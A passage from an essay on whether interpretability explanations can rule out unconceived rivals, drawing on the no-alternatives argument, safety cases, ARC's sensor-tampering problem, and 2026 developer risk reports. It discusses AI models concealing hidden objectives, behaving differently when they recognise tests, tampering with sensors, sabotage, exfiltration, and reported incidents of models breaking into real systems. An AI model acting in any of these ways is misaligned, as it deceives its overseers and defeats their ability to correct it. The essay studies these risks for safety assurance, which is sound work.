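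1. If we already knew how many alternatives there were, a failed search would not change our belief in the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two numbers that Y might take, the larger makes the theory less likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure less likely.

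Given these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives always raises the probability that the theory is adequate, even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

A failed search for alternatives may raise a theory's probability of being adequate only slightly. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many, and its probability of being adequate is 0.9 if there are none and 0.3 if there are many. Before the search, that probability is 0.6 overall. The search must fail if there are no alternatives. If there are many, it fails 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. A failed search therefore raises the probability to 0.8 when the problem is easy, but only to about 0.62 when it is hard.

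| What scientists know about the problem | Probability that the theory is adequate after a failed search |
|---|---|
| It is easy | 0.80 |
| It is hard | 0.62 |
| It is equally likely to be either | 0.69 |

In the last case, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.61, a larger proportional increase than the theory's. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge the objection that failure may support "this is too difficult for us" more strongly than it supports the theory, and they have no general proof that it doesn't.

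van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, thinks the no alternatives argument begs the question against empiricists, since it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. Tushar Menon argued that the argument's effect is significant only if people choose implausible priors for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had suggested basing such priors on a research programme's record. If similar theories in the programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and perhaps the new theory does too.

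### What an interpretability team would have to record

Dawid and colleagues don't discuss neural networks, but a team could apply their argument to a mechanism if it first made a real search for rival explanations. If nobody looks for rivals, nobody will find any, however many exist, so the fifth assumption fails and the absence of a published rival provides no evidence. In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén makes a related point about science in general, that how likely a theory is to have unknown rivals depends on social and historical factors, such as the structure of scientific communities.

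A useful record would include:

- who searched, for how long, and whether they had anything to gain from finding a rival
- which units, alignment maps and mathematical vocabulary they could use
- what would count as a rival, decided in advance (for Dawid and colleagues, two theories that make the same predictions are one theory)
- every candidate they rejected, with the reason, and every search that produced nothing
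- how often the same people find a rival when there is one to find.

The last item is a way to estimate difficulty. The team could take a network for which two good explanations exist, show the searchers only one, and measure how often they find the other. In the example above, a success rate of 80% would justify the first row of the table, and 10% would justify the second. The searchers must not have read about the network, which is hard to ensure with AI agents.

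The argument also works better for general claims than for detailed ones. Before the Large Hadron Collider experiments, particle physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism because they believed nothing else could account for the data, but they had no such confidence in any specific version of it. Similarly, an interpretability team might have good grounds for saying that a network stores the state of a game long before it has any grounds for saying how the network does so.

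### Do simpler and better explanations deserve more confidence?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* draws on several philosophical traditions to develop a similar set of explanatory virtues for interpretability. These virtues help researchers choose among stated explanations. They can also make serious rivals seem unlikely, but they justify reserving less belief for unstated explanations only if those explanations are less likely to have the same virtues.

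The most direct argument for reserving less belief is that there are only so many simple explanations. If we write explanations as strings of binary digits, only 2,046 can have ten digits or fewer. So if a very short explanation fits the evidence, few others can be equally short. Anyone who thinks shorter explanations are more likely to be true then has less reason to worry about explanations nobody has stated.

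But the length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The discrete logarithm and "mine and yours" both made simpler explanations possible, but earlier researchers had not tried those terms. A complicated explanation is therefore a stronger reason to enlarge the catch-all than a simple one is to shrink it.

It is also unclear how often simple explanations of networks are true. Salmon treats a prior as a rough estimate of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed, and that rate differs between fields. Physicists often prize simplicity, but archaeologists would reject drought alone as too simple an explanation of why people abandoned a large dwelling in fourteenth-century Arizona. Interpretability has no comparable record of which kinds of explanation succeed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers choose among equally well-fitting explanations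 using biases they rarely validate. Networks also often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and the simplest adequate account would include only one.

Scope and fruitfulness are more promising, because they can provide evidence about L. For example, the wave theory of light implies that a bright spot will appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. The spot does appear, and this is strong evidence for the theory because it would be very surprising if the theory were wrong. Even so, physicists later abandoned the ether that Fresnel's version of the theory relied on.

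Researchers can also misjudge what would be surprising, as they did with the absolute-value intervention. A team that wants to justify reserving less belief for unstated explanations should therefore predict a surprising result, then run the same experiment on networks that work differently to see whether the result is as unusual as it seemed.

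## What can a safety argument rest on an explanation that may have unknown rivals?

A team that assigns some probability to explanations it hasn't thought of still has to decide whether its model is safe to use. How much those explanations matter depends on what the team wants to show. It needs only one correct hypothesis to show that a network contains a dangerous mechanism, but to show that the network contains none, it needs a hypothesis space that includes every form such a mechanism could take.

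Suppose 10% of models of some type have a hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues when it can and conceals from its developers. A team lists every form of hidden objective it has thought of and searches one model of this type for them. The search never misses a listed form, never finds an unlisted one, and raises a false alarm on 1% of models without a hidden objective.

| Share of hidden objectives that have a listed form | Probability of a hidden objective after an alarm | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean search |
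|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

Extending the list from half of all hidden objectives to nearly all of them hardly changes what the team should believe after an alarm, but it cuts the risk that remains after a clean search by a factor of nearly 50. Better tools could not achieve this reduction, because the search is already perfect for everything on the list.

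An alarm can also be mistaken. For example, an alignment map can create a parasite feature that a team might take for a dangerous mechanism. But anyone who suspects this can test that specific claim on new inputs. A partly wrong description of a mechanism can also still be a useful warning. The first researchers to study the Othello network correctly concluded that it stored the board, although they were wrong about how it encoded it.

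### A safety case for "no hidden objective"

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A very short one for the claim that a model has no hidden objective might look like this:

| Step | Claim | Does it assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hidden objective would have to make some difference inside the model | No |
| 2 | It would take one of the forms on the team's list | Yes |
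| 3 | The team's tools can find each listed form | Only that the team has tested enough varieties of each form |
| 4 | The team used the tools on this model and found nothing | No |
| 5 | The team's explanation of the model's good behaviour passed its causal tests, so it will also hold in deployment | Yes |
| 6 | The model has no hidden objective | Yes, because it depends on steps 2 and 5 |

Step 3 is the easiest to check, since researchers can plant objectives and count how many the tools find. Step 2 is much harder. Suppose the tools look for a direction in the activations that represents the objective. A model might instead have many separate heuristics that together favour one outcome without representing it anywhere, so the tools would have no such direction to find.

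Step 5 fails if a different explanation predicts the same good behaviour in the tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such rival. It allows that a model could be misaligned (have goals its developers would reject), decide that it must not be caught, and so might do nothing noticeable for many months, even after release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for its earlier models, because their ability to act covertly was limited and the company would have expected some failures along the way. Researchers can debate this rival and look for evidence against it because somebody has stated it.

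### Doubts that nobody has raised

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. A defeater may challenge the conclusion (someone finds a hidden objective), the evidence (the team searched an older version of the model) or the inference from the evidence to the conclusion (the search covered only the listed forms). John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed eliminative argumentation, a method in which engineers list defeaters and try to eliminate each one. Their confidence depends on how many of the identified defeaters they have eliminated, such as nine out of ten.

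A score of nine out of ten means that the team has eliminated nine of the ten doubts it identified, not that the system has a 90% probability of being safe. Some doubts matter more than others, and the count leaves out any that nobody has raised. If a colleague thinks of ten more, the score falls to nine out of 20 even though the model and the evidence haven't changed, but the lower score is based on a more complete list of doubts.

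Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want arguments in Assurance 2.0, their framework for safety cases, to be indefeasible. This means considering the possible objections so thoroughly that no unexamined doubt could overturn the conclusion. The idea comes from a philosophical theory of knowledge, on which a justified true belief counts as knowledge only if no further truth would undermine the justification.

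The criticism is that nobody can show that an unexamined doubt would make no difference, because showing this would require examining the doubt. Davey's requirement that an explanation would remain the best if inquiry continued has the same problem. In practice, assessors have to judge whether the authors searched hard enough for defeaters and whether the doubts they recorded are small enough to accept. This is reasonable and probably catches a good deal of carelessness, but the assessors can be wrong in the same way as the authors.

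Anthropic had to revise one of its assessments for this reason. Its first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what the company later found there. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The probability assigned to a catch-all should likewise rise after a surprise, because one omission is evidence of others.

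### Two kinds of number that pass the same test

Even a complete list of mechanisms would not be enough if researchers could not tell which one was at work in a given case. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that chooses actions by predicting what a set of sensors will show. The AI might predict smiling faces because people will be happy, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. ARC asks whether researchers can always tell two such mechanisms apart efficiently by looking at the predictor's internal behaviour.

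The best candidate for a counterexample comes from number theory. Fermat's test for whether *n* is prime picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

A number *n* passes every time if no prime divides it twice and, for each prime *p* that divides it, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because the only prime that divides it is itself. The number 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

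Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers for primality can ignore them. They matter more when someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has another property. If few primes have that property and many other numbers do, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions predicted to produce smiling faces may choose to tamper with a sensor, even if nobody did so during training.

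Mathematicians can now separate the two cases with the Rabin–Miller test, which searches for numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, the only such numbers below *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. For 561 there are others, including 67, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, and the test finds 67 when it starts from *a* = 2.

Mathematicians knew about Carmichael numbers for decades before they found fast tests in the 1970s that could tell them apart from primes. They had both hypotheses about a number that passed Fermat's test, that it was prime or that it was a Carmichael number, but no quick way to find out which was true. ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from Fermat's, so a training process might find the equivalent of Fermat's test and nothing stronger.

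ARC had no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently. Even so, the essay gave only about a 20% chance that a general principle ruling out sensor tampering is true. The principle would have to hold for every possible circuit, and people can hardly search for counterexamples properly until someone defines "distinct mechanisms". If the principle is false, interpretability could fail in a way that a longer list of hypotheses would not fix, because no efficient procedure would recognise tampering however well researchers understood the network. Developers would then need another safeguard, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do.

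### How much assurance should people expect?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models. It would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That is a more modest goal than detecting all of them, but nobody can know that a scan finds most problems without estimating how many there are.

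The next month, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for lower expectations. Current tools leave errors that nobody can explain, and researchers who find no deception cannot be sure they haven't missed it. Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either, since a capable model could deceive its testers, so he recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

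Nanda's team later adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. It chooses proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal, and judges methods by how much they help with those tasks, rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the programme, mentions one result in its favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a suspiciously perfect 0% for misalignment, but the score rose to 8% when researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested.

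The researchers could cast doubt on the 0% without a full account of how the model recognises tests. They would need much more to establish that 8% is the right figure, because the model may recognise tests in other ways that the subtraction left intact, and the subtraction may have disturbed something else.

The review supports the programme but criticises it for not explaining how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the safety goal. This criticism is fair, because researchers who use proxies no longer have to list every mechanism but still have to think of the ways a proxy could mislead them.

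A more modest case for interpretability is that it adds a partly independent check. Amodei compared it to a test set, because training can teach a model to look well behaved without putting the same pressure on its internals. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an interpretability audit alone misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 5%. If the audit misses 90% of the models that the behavioural tests miss, the two together miss 9%, so the audit adds very little.

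Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why the behavioural tests fail. A model that conceals its objective when answering may still represent it internally, where an audit could find it. But if nobody has conceived of that kind of objective, the audit's designers will probably overlook it for the same reason the tests' designers did.

### What developers relied on in 2026

Anthropic's published assessments have used interpretability as supporting evidence. In its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability work in support of its claim that the model could not undermine the company's alignment tests. It based its April assessment of Mythos Preview mainly on behavioural audits, internal trial use, checks on training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities. Anthropic said a "limited amount" of interpretability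 work on recent models gave it further reassurance.

By November, interpretability had a more specific use, helping to measure evaluation awareness for the system card that describes Claude Mythos 5.2's abilities and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that the card hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

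A low score on this measure is also weaker evidence than a high one. A score of 1 means that the awareness did not appear in the tools' readouts, either because the model had none or because the tools could not detect it. Unless the judge often found awareness that wasn't there, 43% is best read as a minimum.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* deals with omissions more explicitly. It defines misalignment as a property of a computation that a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood it, perhaps with interpretability tools that do not exist yet. A computation can therefore count as misaligned even if nobody can observe it. This means present tools cannot directly show that a model is free of misalignment, so Anthropic has to argue from indirect evidence.

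*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the argument divides the risk:

total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The listed pathways include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping to run on outside computers. The formula is complete because any naturally arising risk must come through either a listed pathway or an unlisted one, but it doesn't show how large the risk from unlisted pathways is. Anthropic's seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is meant to show that this risk is small. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could come up with.

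Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more specific objection in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Success against eight listed dangers would be good evidence about unlisted ones only if Anthropic had not specifically prepared for the eight, as with a held-out test set. But Anthropic designed its monitors to look for those eight. The same objection applies to an interpretability tool that its designers tested on the planted objectives they had used to build it. Mowshowitz also suggests having the monitors flag anything they cannot interpret, which would work as a crude catch-all.

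Much of the August argument depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight deliberately. If they lack this ability, the fact that nobody has observed a pervasive hidden objective is good evidence that there isn't one. Like Perrin's argument about Brownian motion, this partly avoids the need to list every alternative. Hidden objectives could take countless forms, but any that influenced the model widely without being noticed would require skill at concealment, so evidence against that skill is evidence against all of them.

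Anthropic acknowledges some of the argument's limits. A model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during the tests meant to measure them. An objective that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed even if the model had no skill at concealment, and Anthropic is less confident about ruling out such objectives. The evidence will also weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

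In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

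The review was relatively light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their review is therefore an independent opinion of the argument and only indirectly a check on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff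 and before release. Its safeguards include containment, blocking and monitoring, all of which can work without an explanation of the model's mechanism.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing such documents. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims that an outsider could clearly verify or falsify. A safety case that stated its hypothesis space would at least give an auditor a specific claim to challenge.

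### Relying less on completeness

If several explanations survive the tests, a safety case can rest only on what they all imply. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish and which interventions produced that evidence. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the earlier example of a model that refuses harmful requests, the surviving explanations might agree only about the tested prompts, in which case the safety case could cover only those prompts.

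Resting the safety argument on what the stated explanations have in common resolves non-identifiability but not incompleteness, because an unstated explanation might contradict the shared claim. The exception is a shared claim that is itself an experimental result, since any later explanation would have to account for it.

Limiting the claim to tested conditions also helps, as long as the team can keep the model within them. That is feasible for a model that sorts invoices and much harder for an agent with internet access. The team also has to know what the conditions are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. A safety claim limited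 to "simulated environments" would not have covered these cases, and the people running the tests would not have known that it no longer applied.

Other evidence does not depend on the mechanism. If a model handles 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such requests. But over a billion requests, that rate could still mean 300,000 failures, and the estimate is no longer valid if the requests change or the model can tell a test from real use. Restricting what the model can access limits the harm it can do whatever its objective, though people still have to anticipate ways around the restrictions. The guarantee from a compact proof also holds even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but so far researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks.

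When a claim depends on having considered the alternatives, researchers can state how they searched for them. Anthropic did this when it looked for further cybersecurity incidents, although it was searching for events rather than explanations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan did not cover a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

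These details help a reader judge how far to trust a clean result. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time, so this search probably catches more than half. But a search that catches 80% would find all four 41% of the time, so this one could easily be missing one in five. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the search may be worse at spotting incidents unlike them. In a search for rival explanations, planted rivals could serve the same purpose as the four known incidents.

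A team could use this to revise the short safety case's conclusion that the model has no hidden objective. The team might instead claim that it searched for five specified forms of hidden objective and found none, using tools that had found eight of ten objectives planted by people outside the team. It would also state what work and access the model will be limited to, and estimate the worst harm the model could do within those limits if it had another form of hidden objective. A regulator might find this less reassuring than the original claim, but could check much more of it.
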